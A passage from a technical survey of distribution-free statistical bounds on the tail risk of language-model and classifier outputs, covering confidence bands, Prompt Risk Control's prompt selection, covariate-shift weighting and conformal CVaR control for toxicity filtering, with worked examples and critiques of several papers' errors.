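A user with a target of 0.35 could therefore use this filter setting with the Berk–Jones band, but would have to block more outputs with DKW. If the user chose the loss level of 0.2 in advance, a single binomial count gives a bound of 0.43, which is tighter than the DKW bound of 0.56.

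Human ratings often come on a short scale, where a simpler construction can work as well as the band. If the only possible losses were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the user would need bounds at just ten levels. In the example, ten Clopper–Pearson bounds with an error probability of 0.005 each give a CVaR bound of about 0.30, which is slightly tighter than the Berk–Jones bound and requires no special software.

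### Cutting the band down to the tail

The full Berk–Jones band uses part of its permitted error on ranks that don't affect CVaR. At β = 0.9 in the running example, roughly the lowest 920 of the 1,000 heights are below 0.9, so the bound never uses them. Snell and colleagues introduced a truncated band that requires the heights to be valid only from some rank *k* upwards. Because this band has fewer chances to fail, each remaining rank can have a larger *c* and a greater height.

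Choosing *k* is slightly circular, since *c* depends on *k* and the heights depend on *c*. The method uses binary search to find the smallest *k* whose height is at least β when computed with the *c* for that *k*. The calculation uses *n*, δ and β but no losses, so it does not bias the result. A two-sided version, for the VaR interval, also drops the ranks above the interval's upper end.

Truncation cannot help much in the example. Even if *c* were the full 0.05 at every rank, which is more than a valid band could use, the CVaR bound would be about 0.26, so the truncated bound must lie between that and 0.32. The truncated band is also a poor basis for bounding the mean, because it has zero height below rank *k*.

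### What the experiments found

Snell and colleagues tested the bands on classifiers. In the main comparison, a model labelled each MS-COCO photo with a set of object types from a list of 80. A type entered the set if its score reached a threshold, which was the setting being calibrated. The loss was one minus the average of two rates: the share of types present in the photo that the set included, and the share of absent types that it left out. Each of 1,000 trials used 500 photos for calibration and 1,500 for testing, with δ = 0.05.

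This loss can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so the upward search from the first section does not apply. They considered 500 thresholds and gave each band an error probability of δ/500, which makes all 500 bands valid together. The method then picked the threshold with the lowest bound. The results for CVaR at β = 0.9 and for the VaR interval from 0.85 to 0.95 were:

| Method | CVaR guaranteed | CVaR on test data | Interval guaranteed | Interval on test data |
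|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW, quantile by quantile | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.744 | 0.146 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov band | 0.971 | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.144 |
| Order statistics on a grid | 0.454 | 0.208 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones, one-sided | 0.419 | 0.207 | 0.183 | 0.137 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones, two-sided | – | – | 0.182 | 0.137 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band is the DKW band with an exactly computed width, and it performs poorly here because that width is nearly as large as the tail. With an error probability of 0.0001 and 500 photos, the DKW formula gives a width of 0.096. The tail has a probability of 0.1, so the band assigns the maximum loss of 1 to 96% of it.

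The first row puts DKW at an unnecessary disadvantage because the error probability was divided a second time, among 50 quantiles, although the DKW inequality already covers all quantiles at once. This widened the band to about 0.115, more than the entire tail, so every threshold received the same useless bound of 1. The second row is a fairer comparison for the constant-width band, and Berk–Jones still beats it by a wide margin.

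Truncation lowered the guaranteed CVaR from 0.453 to 0.419, which is still twice the CVaR on the test photos. The chosen thresholds hardly differed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound gave almost no guarantee, but minimising it still led to a threshold with a CVaR of 0.228, because a loose bound can rank thresholds well. The looseness would matter more for a filter with a fixed target α, because the filter cannot be loosened further once the bound reaches α.

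A bound built for one measure can be tighter for that measure than one that covers the whole distribution. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound guaranteed a mean loss of at most 0.055, compared with 0.088 for Berk–Jones and 0.142 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The mean loss on the test data was 0.048 with all three. The order-statistic bound was also tighter for a single VaR level, as the previous section reported.

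A second experiment used the Berk–Jones band throughout and varied the measure that the threshold was chosen to minimise. On Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, choosing thresholds to minimise CVaR instead of the mean lowered the guaranteed CVaR from 0.700 to 0.570 but raised the guaranteed mean loss from 0.147 to 0.241. On MS-COCO, the same change lowered the guaranteed CVaR only slightly, from 0.472 to 0.453.

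The truncated band also gave the lowest CVaR guarantees in a test on nursery-school applications. Snell and colleagues ranked the applicants with a classifier and bounded the CVaR separately for families in two financial situations, using 500 calibration cases from each. None of these tasks involved generated text, but *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) later applied the same bands to black-box language models, and Chen and colleagues used DKW and Berk–Jones as baselines for toxicity filtering.

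### Why the bounds are valid but loose

The guarantee holds at every sample size because the uniform and Beta distributions used to derive the heights are exact for every *n*, and the DKW inequality doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation either. Only the value of *c* in the worked example was approximate, and software can compute the exact value.

The looseness comes mainly from requiring the band to hold at every quantile. As Chen and colleagues point out, such a band bounds all weighted averages of quantiles at once, so the actual confidence for any particular one is typically much higher than 1 − δ. The band fails if *F* dips below it at a single point, but an error at one rank rarely breaks the CVaR bound, which fails only if the true quantiles exceed their bounds on average across the whole tail.

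The running example shows how pessimistic the combination is. At the limit of the Berk–Jones band, 0.67% of all losses equal 1. If that were the true share, a sample of 1,000 losses would have a probability of only 0.0012 of containing no loss equal to 1. The bound then adds up equally unlikely shortfalls at the other ranks, even though the user asked for protection only against events with a total probability of 0.05.

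Snell and colleagues measured the effect by counting failures over 1,000 trials. With one fixed threshold on Go Emotions and on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, the Berk–Jones bands and their truncated forms failed somewhere in 2.0% to 4.3% of trials, not far below the permitted 5%. The VaR-interval bounds computed from those bands failed in at most 0.5%. When the method chose among 500 thresholds on MS-COCO, the CVaR bound never failed for any band. Much of that extra conservatism comes from dividing δ by 500, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds produce similar losses and their bands tend to fail in the same trials.

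If a filter's loss rises with λ, the user doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds, because the upward search allows each band to be computed with the full δ. In the running example, dividing δ among 500 thresholds would raise the DKW bound from 0.56 to 0.80. The one-sided DKW inequality is enough here, because errors in the other direction cannot make the CVaR bound too low. Chen and colleagues use the two-sided inequality, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and would raise the bound from 0.56 to 0.60.

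The band gives looser bounds, but it lets the user choose the risk measure after seeing the data. In the example, the Berk–Jones band certifies with 95% confidence that the mean loss is at most 0.035, the VaR at 0.9 is at most 0.1 and the CVaR at 0.9 is at most 0.32, all simultaneously. The bound on the mean is almost as low as the 0.034 from the tighter form of Hoeffding's bound, which bounds only the mean. If an auditor later asked for the CVaR at 0.95, the same band would give a bound of about 0.49, with no new ratings and no further correction to δ.

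## Prompt Risk Control: choosing a prompt with a bound on its tail loss

A system prompt is an instruction, such as "You are a helpful chatbot", that a developer places before every user query. Developers usually write several and keep the one with the best average score on a validation set. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023; ICLR 2024) first uses confidence bands on the loss distribution to reject prompts whose tail risk may be too high.

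### The procedure

The developer first fixes a list of candidate prompts. A candidate can combine an instruction with a worked example, so five of each give 25 candidates. The model then answers the same validation queries under every candidate, and the developer scores all the outputs. For each candidate *p*, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the chosen risk $R(p)$ and rejects the candidate if the bound is above α. The set of survivors, $\hat P$, satisfies

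$$P\big(R(p)\le\alpha\ \text{ for every } p\in\hat P\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Because the guarantee covers all the survivors at once, the developer can deploy any of them. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves that the choice can depend on the same validation data, so the developer can pick the survivor with the highest average helpfulness without collecting more data. If no candidate survives, the developer has to improve the model or accept a higher risk.

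The method also works for a model accessed through a company's API, provided the company does not change the model unannounced. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the outputs are, must also be the same in validation and deployment.

The risk can be the mean, VaR, CVaR or a measure of how unequally the loss falls on different queries. The best-known measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient,

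$$\mathrm{Gini}=\frac{2\int_0^1 p\,F^{-1}(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1F^{-1}(p)\,dp}-1,$$

which is 0 when every query has the same loss and approaches 1 when a few queries account for all of it. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) bounds the numerator and the denominator separately. This requires a band on both sides of the loss distribution, because a low denominator also raises the ratio.

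### What it costs to test twenty prompts

Suppose there are 20 candidate prompts, all slightly too risky, and each bound holds with 95% confidence. Each candidate then has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances were independent and exactly 5%, at least one candidate would pass 64% of the time, and the developer would deploy an overly risky prompt.

With the Bonferroni correction, each bound must instead hold with probability 1 − 0.05/20 = 0.9975. The probability that at least one unsafe prompt passes is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. This holds even if the bounds are dependent, which matters because all the candidates answer the same queries. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same correction for 20 candidate thresholds, giving each a Clopper–Pearson bound at level 1 − δ/20.

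If the 1,000 losses of the running example came from one of the 20 prompts, the correction would have these effects:

| Quantity | One prompt, δ = 0.05 | Twenty prompts, 0.0025 each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, simple Hoeffding bound | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Share of losses above 0.2, Clopper–Pearson bound | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| CVaR at 0.9, DKW bound | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Clean cases needed to certify VaR at 0.99 | 299 | 597 |

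The number of clean cases roughly doubles because 0.0025 is the square of 0.05, which doubles the logarithm in the formula. With 400 prompts, it would triple. Once the first few candidates are on the list, adding more therefore raises the requirement fairly little, and a large validation set makes the effect smaller still. With 3,500 queries, an exact binomial test of VaR at 0.925 lets a single prompt pass if at most 6.7% of its outputs exceed the loss limit, and this maximum falls to 6.3% with 20 prompts.

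*Prompt Risk Control* mentions the correction only in its discussion and an appendix. A developer who followed the main description could easily compute every bound at the full δ and get a much weaker guarantee than intended. The correction divides δ by the number of pairs of prompt and loss, which is 40 when 20 prompts are scored for both toxicity and inaccuracy.

Unlike filter thresholds, candidate prompts have no natural order that would make the correction unnecessary. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the correction by picking a single candidate on a development set and testing only that one on fresh data, at the full δ. This requires separate data for the selection and leaves no second candidate to fall back on if the first fails. In the paper's experiments, 12 of 20 data splits led to a certificate.

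A less drastic option is Pareto testing, from *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022). As Farzaneh and Simeone describe it, the method uses one part of the data to discard candidates that another candidate beats on every objective, and to rank the rest by how likely they are to be safe. It then tests the remaining candidates in that order on the other part of the data, using the sequential test described earlier for VaR. They also describe a version for prompt templates that adds prior beliefs to the ranking, such as the belief that longer and more detailed templates are usually more reliable. A wrong belief can make the method stop too early, but the guarantee still holds.

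### The original experiments

The experiments in *Prompt Risk Control* used models from 2022 and 2023 that are far weaker than today's, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Model | Loss | Scored cases | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | 1 if all ten attempts fail the tests, otherwise 0 | 500 | Mean |
| Chat | Flan-T5-XXL, 11.3 billion | Machine-scored toxicity | 3,500 | VaR at 0.925 |
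| Chat with hostile queries | Flan-T5-XXL | Machine-scored toxicity | 40,000, from ordinary chat | Median |
| Summaries of patients' questions | Falcon Instruct, 40 billion | 1 minus word overlap with a reference summary | 500 | Gini coefficient |

The programming experiment bounded the mean error rate of one system prompt, with and without three worked examples, in 100 random trials. It did not choose between prompts. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines the tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality with a binomial one, was close to the error rate on held-out tasks and tighter than the simple Hoeffding bound. An exact binomial bound would have been tighter still, since the loss was always 0 or 1.

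The chatbot experiment comes closest to the problem of rare bad outputs. It compared 20 system prompts on queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored toxicity, and a separate reward model scored helpfulness. A prompt passed if a Berk–Jones band showed, with δ = 0.05, that at least 92.5% of outputs had a toxicity score of at most 0.05.

The prompt with the highest average helpfulness told the chatbot to share wisdom and be friendly, but it exceeded the toxicity limit on the test data. With this prompt, the output at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity advised a user to put a bomb in a roller coaster. The most helpful prompt that passed told the chatbot to spread positivity and be kind, and it stayed within the limit. With that prompt, the chatbot refused the roller-coaster request, and the output at the same percentile was a harmless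 definition of a honky-tonk.

This is a striking difference for such similar prompts. All the candidates were variations on "You are a helpful chatbot", and none told the model to refuse harmful requests. But the roller-coaster answers are a single example, and the guarantee puts no limit on the most toxic 7.5% of outputs under the chosen prompt. The method can also bound CVaR, which would cover those outputs, but none of the four experiments did so. The guarantee also applies only to Detoxify's score, which depends on the response alone, so a politely worded answer to a dangerous question could get a low toxicity score.

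For the medical summaries, the researchers required a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33. The prompt they selected spread the loss more evenly than the prompt with the best average, but its average quality was lower. A low Gini coefficient does not show that a model is safe, though. A model with a loss of 0.85 on every query would have a coefficient of 0, while the running example has a coefficient of about 0.93 and a mean loss of only 0.021.

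Two further attempts, which used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarise news articles from two datasets, failed because the bounds on tail loss were too close to 1 to be informative. Typical losses were already 0.80 to 0.85, so choosing among such prompts would not have helped.

### A later test with more models

In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale. They combined six models with two system prompts and two decoding settings to get 24 candidates. The models, which included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were newer than those in the original experiments but still small. Three other language models judged the outputs on 11 benchmarks for safety, toxicity, truthfulness and related qualities. The loss is 1 − s/100, where s is the judges' combined score from 0 to 100.

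The candidate with the lowest mean loss, 0.176, had a VaR at 0.9 of 0.504, the 18th lowest of the 24 candidates. The candidate that StepCOPS selected had a higher mean loss, 0.214, but the second-lowest VaR, 0.349. Because the candidates differed in model and decoding as well as in system prompt, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

StepCOPS uses one sample of 4,000 queries to propose a VaR limit for each candidate, then checks each limit on a fresh sample of 2,500 with an exact binomial test. It replaces the Bonferroni correction with Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with δ/24, the next smallest with δ/23 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The thresholds are never stricter than Bonferroni's, and the guarantee is the same. Over 500 trials, Holm's procedure certified 10.8 candidates on average, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni, and lowered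 the certified VaR of the selected candidate from 0.391 to 0.376. A Berk–Jones band, the type of bound that the original chatbot experiment used, gave a certified VaR of 0.425.

The limit held for the selected candidate in 96.4% of trials, consistent with the 95% guarantee. Shihab and colleagues stress that the limit applies to the judges' score and does not directly bound harm to people.

### Queries from a different population

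All these bounds assume that the validation queries come from the same population as the queries the deployed model will receive. *Prompt Risk Control* also covers the case where the developer has scored queries from one population, the source, but only unscored queries from another, the target. For example, a hospital might have clinical notes with reference summaries from another hospital, but only notes without summaries from its own wards.

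The method gives each query an importance weight, which is its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the source. Suppose 20% of source queries and 50% of target queries are medical, and the queries of each type are otherwise alike in both populations. A medical query then has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and any other query has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The developer keeps each scored query with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, here 2.5. This keeps all the medical queries and about a quarter of the others. Of 1,000 scored queries, about 200 of each type remain, which matches the target's mix. In general, *n* queries shrink to about *n*/*b*, where *b* is the largest weight.

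In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and the method for this comes largely from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The developer trains a classifier to tell source queries from target queries, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a query a probability *g* of coming from the source, the estimated weight is 1/*g* − 1. Since the classifier may be wrong, the developer sorts queries into bins by estimated weight and counts the source and target queries in each bin. Clopper–Pearson bounds on the share of each population that falls in a bin give a lower and an upper limit for the weight in that bin. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − $\delta_w$.

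Prompt Risk Control uses the midpoint of each interval as the weight and builds a lower confidence band *G* from the queries it keeps. It then lowers the band to allow for errors in the weights:

$$G_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\Big\{G(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},\,0\Big\},$$

where ε is the width of the widest weight interval and must be below 1. (The paper prints a minimum instead of a maximum, apparently by mistake, since the band could then never rise above 0.) The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ − $\delta_w$.

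This allowance can easily be larger than the tail. In the medical example with $\delta_w$ = 0.05, 1,000 queries from each population give an interval of about 2.0 to 3.1 for the medical weight. The interval is wider than 1, so there is no bound. With 10,000 from each, ε is about 0.34 and the allowance is about 0.51, which is too large even to bound the median. With 100,000 from each, the allowance is still about 0.12, which is larger than the 10% tail, so the bound on CVaR at 0.9 is the maximum loss.

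The experiment with hostile queries used this method to bound the median toxicity of responses to a red-team dataset, in which people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary chat queries and 38,961 unscored red-team queries. They chose one system prompt beforehand and bounded its median toxicity on the red-team queries with 90% confidence. The weighted bound was 0.01541, which was correct but almost 19 times the median of 0.00083 on test data. A bound that ignored the shift was 0.00078, slightly too low. Bounding the median also does not limit how toxic the worst half of the responses can be.

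VaR allows a less wasteful way to handle uncertain weights. Park and colleagues treat losses that are either 0 or 1, such as whether toxicity exceeds a limit. They give cases with a loss of 1 the highest weight in their intervals and all other cases the lowest weight in theirs, then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the queries they keep. In the medical example with 10,000 queries from each population, uncertainty in the weights would raise a 3% exceedance rate to only about 3.3%, before allowing for sampling error in the rate itself.

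They tested their method on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels, with a limit of 10% on how often the set missed the right label. Over nine shifts with 100 trials each, their method's average error stayed between 5% and 8%. Ignoring the shift led to an error of 36% in the worst case, on infographics. To meet the limit on those images, their method had to return an average of 216 of the 345 possible labels.

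The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to check. A query must have the same distribution of losses in both populations, and every kind of query in the target must also occur in the source, since weighting cannot make up for missing cases. The unscored queries must be a random sample of the queries the model will face, which a red-team dataset can only approximate because future attackers may try other attacks. Both populations must also be spread fairly evenly within each bin, up to a tolerance that the user sets. Park and colleagues say there is no systematic way to choose this tolerance. They used 0.001 for images, and the red-team experiment used 0.00001.

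## Filtering outputs by a machine score: conformal tail risk control for language models

A developer who has chosen a system prompt can reduce the tail risk further by discarding individual answers. The loss is the human score, which nobody can collect while a user waits, so the filter has to rely on the machine score. In July 2025, at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues presented a method for choosing the filter's threshold.

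Conformal distortion risk control can limit most weighted averages of quantiles, but the paper focuses on CVaR. The method estimates CVaR directly and adds a margin for sampling error, without bounding the rest of the loss distribution. In the running example, this gives a bound of 0.25, compared with 0.32 from the Berk–Jones band. However, the new bound reaches 95% confidence only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

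### One loss from several answers

The filter described so far takes one answer per prompt. Chen and colleagues have the model generate a candidate set of several answers. The filter keeps the candidates whose machine score is below λ, and the loss is the highest human score among them. If it keeps none, the system abstains and the loss is zero.

Suppose the model gives four answers to a prompt:

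| Order of generation | Machine score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

At λ = 0.2 the filter keeps only the third answer, so the loss is 0.05. At λ = 0.4 it also keeps the second, and the loss rises to 0.4. At λ = 0.6 it also keeps the first, and the loss stays at 0.4. At λ = 0.9 it keeps every answer, and the loss is 0.9.

Raising λ can only add answers to the kept set, so the highest human score in the set cannot fall. This holds even when the two scores disagree, as they do for the first two answers. If the loss were the human score of the first answer to pass, it would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 as λ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and the upward search for a threshold would be invalid.

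Using the worst score also lets the developer show the user any kept answer, such as the one with the lowest machine score or the most informative one. No kept answer has a higher human score than the worst one, so a bound on the CVaR of the worst score also applies to the shown answer, however the developer chooses it.

This freedom makes the method conservative. Suppose each kept answer independently has a 1% chance of a human score of 0.8 and otherwise scores 0. With 30 kept answers per prompt, 26% of prompts would have at least one bad answer, and the calibrated CVaR at β = 0.9 would be 0.8. If users saw one randomly chosen answer per prompt, the CVaR of those answers' scores would be 0.08.

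It also makes calibration expensive, because raters have to score every candidate for every calibration prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 30 candidates each, they have to give 30,000 ratings to produce 1,000 independent losses.

### Estimating CVaR and adding a margin

The estimate is an L-statistic, meaning a weighted sum of order statistics:

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,L_{(i)}(\lambda),\qquad w_i=\int_{(i-1)/n}^{i/n}\psi(p)\,dp.$$

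For CVaR at 0.9 and 1,000 prompts, the weight is 0 on each of the lowest 900 losses and 1/100 on each of the highest 100. The estimate is therefore the average of the highest 100 losses, which is 0.21 in the running example.

In large samples an L-statistic is approximately normally distributed around the true value, provided the loss distribution is well behaved. The upper confidence bound is therefore

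$$\hat R^+(\lambda)=\hat R(\lambda)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 for 95% confidence. For CVaR, Chen and colleagues derive a simple formula for the variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2(\lambda)=\frac{1}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\Big(\max\{L_i(\lambda),\,L_{(\lceil n\beta\rceil)}(\lambda)\}\Big).$$

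The user raises every loss below the sample VaR up to the VaR, takes the variance of the results, and divides that variance by (1 − β)².

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a quick way to see why this works. It expresses CVaR as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\Big\},$$

and the minimum occurs at *t* = VaR. Once *t* is fixed there, CVaR is a constant plus an ordinary average, and the usual standard error of an average applies. Since max(*L* − *t*, 0) differs from max(*L*, *t*) only by the constant *t*, the two have the same variance. The user has to estimate *t* from the data, but the expression is flat near its minimum, so a small error in *t* hardly matters.

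In the running example the 900th smallest loss is 0, so no loss changes. The average squared loss is 0.0067 and the squared mean is 0.00044, which gives a variance of 0.00626 and a standard deviation of 0.079. Dividing by 1 − β = 0.1 gives $\hat\sigma$ = 0.79, and the bound is

$$0.21+1.645\times\frac{0.79}{\sqrt{1{,}000}}\approx0.25.$$

Two misprints in the February 2025 preprint could mislead anyone who implements the method from it. One is that the main text leaves out the division by √*n*, which would make the margin in this example 1.30, more than the largest possible loss. The paper's algorithm includes the division.

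The other concerns the variance formula for general weights, which the algorithm tells the user to apply. The paper first gives it correctly as an integral over loss levels. Written as a sum, the integral is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\sum_{i,j=1}^{n-1}\psi\Big(\frac in\Big)\psi\Big(\frac jn\Big)\Big(\frac{\min(i,j)}{n}-\frac{ij}{n^2}\Big)\big(L_{(i+1)}-L_{(i)}\big)\big(L_{(j+1)}-L_{(j)}\big).$$

The variance formula in the preprint has 1/*n*² in place of the two gaps between neighbouring losses. It therefore gives the same variance whatever the losses are, which is right only if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

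In the running example, the printed formula would shrink the margin from 0.041 to 0.009 and lower the bound to 0.22, which would hold with about 64% confidence instead of 95%. The formula can also make the margin too large. If all the losses were a tenth as large, the correct margin would be 0.004, but the formula would still give 0.009. The special formula for CVaR avoids this error and agrees with the corrected sum.

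### Why the search has to stop at the first failure

The method then picks the threshold by the upward search from the first section, in practice over a grid of values.

Stopping at the first failure matters more here than for a confidence band, because the L-statistic bound can fall while the losses rise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 losses are 0.5 and the rest are 0. The estimated CVaR at 0.9 is 0.5 and the bound is about 0.58. If a higher threshold raised the other 900 losses to 0.5, the estimate would stay at 0.5, but the bound would fall to 0.5 because its margin above the estimate is zero when all losses are equal. With a target of 0.55, the higher threshold would pass even though the lower one, which is much better, would fail. The upward search stops when the lower threshold fails, so it never reaches the higher one.

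Chen and colleagues also suggest using the thresholds to interpret machine scores. The raw numbers are hard to interpret because a toxicity score of 0.85, for example, may be unacceptable in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study. A developer who computes the threshold for every target α can translate each machine score into the lowest target whose threshold is at least that score. They leave the theory of this translated score to future work.

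### The guarantee is asymptotic

The paper's introduction claims finite-sample guarantees with no assumptions about the language model or the process that generates the data, but the central theorem is only asymptotic.

The theorem also assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one population and that the loss distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. The proof in the appendix further assumes that the loss has a positive density over its whole range. The finite-sample claim is correct only for the paper's two variants that replace the L-statistic bound with a DKW or Berk–Jones band.

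The normal approximation is least reliable when a few large losses dominate the CVaR. A sample that happens to contain too few of them underestimates both the CVaR and the variance, so the margin shrinks when it should be wide. For a population exactly like the running example, the standard skewness correction gives a failure rate of about 7% with 1,000 prompts and 9% with 200, above the permitted 5%.

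A more serious problem appears further out in the tail:

| Tail level β | Sample CVaR | Margin | L-statistic bound | Berk–Jones bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

True CVaR cannot fall as β increases, but the L-statistic bound falls from 0.61 to 0.50 in the last row. The ten worst losses in the sample are all 0.5, so they have no variance and the margin is zero.

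This could easily be wrong. In a population where 0.2% of losses are 1 and another 1.8% are 0.5, the CVaR at 0.99 is 0.6. About 13% of samples of 1,000 would contain no loss of 1, and nearly all of those would give a bound of 0.5, which is below the true CVaR. The Berk–Jones bound avoids this error because it allows for losses larger than any in the sample.

### Measured coverage with 200 calibration cases

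In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the L-statistic method with a small calibration set of 200 cases. The tasks were marking polyps in medical images, labelling objects in MS-COCO photos and labelling emotions in Reddit comments, so none involved generated text. The loss was the share of true pixels or labels that the model missed. They set a CVaR target of 0.4 at β = 0.8 with a required confidence of 90%, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

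The CVaR on the test data stayed within the target in 84.4% of trials for polyps, 84.1% for photos and 84.4% for comments. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method does not give valid control when the calibration set is small.

The shortfall is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues' guarantee is about the CVaR of the population, while Shi and colleagues checked the CVaR of a 500-case test set, which has sampling error. If the method had exactly 90% confidence for the population, the test-set CVaR would stay within the target only about 86% of the time, so a measured 84% corresponds to about 88% confidence for the population.

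Skewness could explain the remaining gap. If 8% of losses are 1 and the rest are 0, the CVaR at 0.8 is exactly 0.4, and the skewness correction lowers the confidence from 90% to about 87%.

The appendix of the same paper repeats the variance formula without the loss gaps, but the experiments probably did not use that version. With 200 cases, the printed formula gives a margin of only 0.022 at these settings. If the experiments had used it, the target would have held on the test data only about 60% of the time for plausible losses.

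For language models, the test is mainly useful for judging the size of the problem. A developer with 200 rated prompts who wants 95% confidence at β = 0.9 has only 20 prompts in the tail, and should expect a larger shortfall if the losses are more skewed than in these tasks.

### Abstention and the lump of zero losses

A filter that abstains on 30% of prompts produces a loss of exactly zero on at least 30% of them, which violates the theorem's assumption that the loss distribution is continuous. Human ratings on a short scale also violate this assumption.

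For CVaR, this seems to be a gap in the proof more than a fault in the method. As Yeh and colleagues note, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula holds for general losses, including those with lumps. The argument above for the standard error needs only that the minimum occur at a single value of *t*. If more than a share β of the losses are zero, that value is 0. If fewer are zero, it lies above 0, and the lump at zero does not affect it.

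The estimate is not normally distributed, even in very large samples, when exactly a share β of the losses are zero and there is a gap between zero and the next possible loss. This happens in the running example, where 90% of the losses are 0, the next is 0.1, and every *t* between the two gives the same CVaR. The effect is small here, though. By a rough calculation, the large-sample failure rate is between 5% and 6%.

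Abstention does more harm indirectly, because a strict filter leaves few losses above zero. The CVaR estimate then rests on fewer cases and has a more skewed distribution, so the normal approximation gets worse as the target gets lower.

### VaR by the bootstrap

VaR needs a different margin. In large samples the variance of a sample quantile is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n\,f(\mathrm{VaR}_\beta)^2},$$

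where *f* is the density of the loss. Where losses are sparse, the density is low and the quantile is uncertain. The density is hard to estimate, so Chen and colleagues use the bootstrap instead. They draw 1,000 new samples from the calibration losses with replacement, compute the VaR of each and use the spread of the results as the standard error.

Many zeros in the sample can make this bound badly wrong. In the running example, the sample VaR at 0.9 is 0. About 53% of bootstrap samples also have a VaR of 0, and the other 47% have a VaR of 0.1. The standard error is therefore 0.05, and the 95% bound is 0.082.

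No output in the example has a loss between 0 and 0.1, so a bound of 0.082 implies that the true VaR is 0. If 89.9% of the population's losses were zero instead of 90%, the true VaR would be 0.1. But about 48% of samples of 1,000 would contain at least 900 zeros and give a bound below 0.1, so a nominal 95% bound would fail almost half the time.

The binomial bound from the section on VaR gives 0.1 on the same data. It is valid at every sample size and needs neither a density nor resampling, so there is little reason to use the bootstrap for VaR.

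### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, generated 40 answers to each prompt. An algorithm then kept up to 32 of them, dropping answers that overlapped too much with others or had high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is to a language model.

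The "human" scores came not from people but from Detoxify, the automatic toxicity classifier also used in *Prompt Risk Control*. The machine scores came from three versions of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased selections of comments, containing only the most and least toxic 15%, 30% or 70%. Their rank correlations with the original Detoxify were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 respectively. This let the researchers vary the disagreement between the two scores without paying for ratings. With human raters, scoring every candidate answer to the 6,000 calibration prompts could have taken up to 192,000 ratings.

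The experiment used tail levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, CVaR targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and 95% confidence. Each run calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the other 40%. To find realistic targets, the researchers removed the highest losses and computed the risk of the rest. In one typical setting, the CVaR was 0.815 after removing the top 1% of losses, 0.356 after removing 10% and 0.145 after removing 20%. High toxicity is not rare when the loss is the worst of up to 32 answers to a provocative prompt.

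The average CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the target for all three types of bound. The L-statistic version came closest, and its gap from the target stayed nearly constant as β rose, while the other two became more conservative. With 6,000 prompts, the DKW band is about 0.018 wide. If the maximum loss is 1, the band fills 3.5% of the tail with maximum losses at β = 0.5 and 17.5% at β = 0.9. For VaR, the L-statistic version was almost exactly on target.

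These results support the claim that the method is less conservative, but they provide little evidence that the 95% confidence level holds. The researchers repeated the L-statistic and DKW runs on only 15 random splits of the same prompts, and the Berk–Jones runs on three because of computing time. They report averages with a band of one standard error, and an average below the target does not show how often individual runs exceed it. Even a method with 90% confidence would have a 21% chance of no failure in 15 independent runs.

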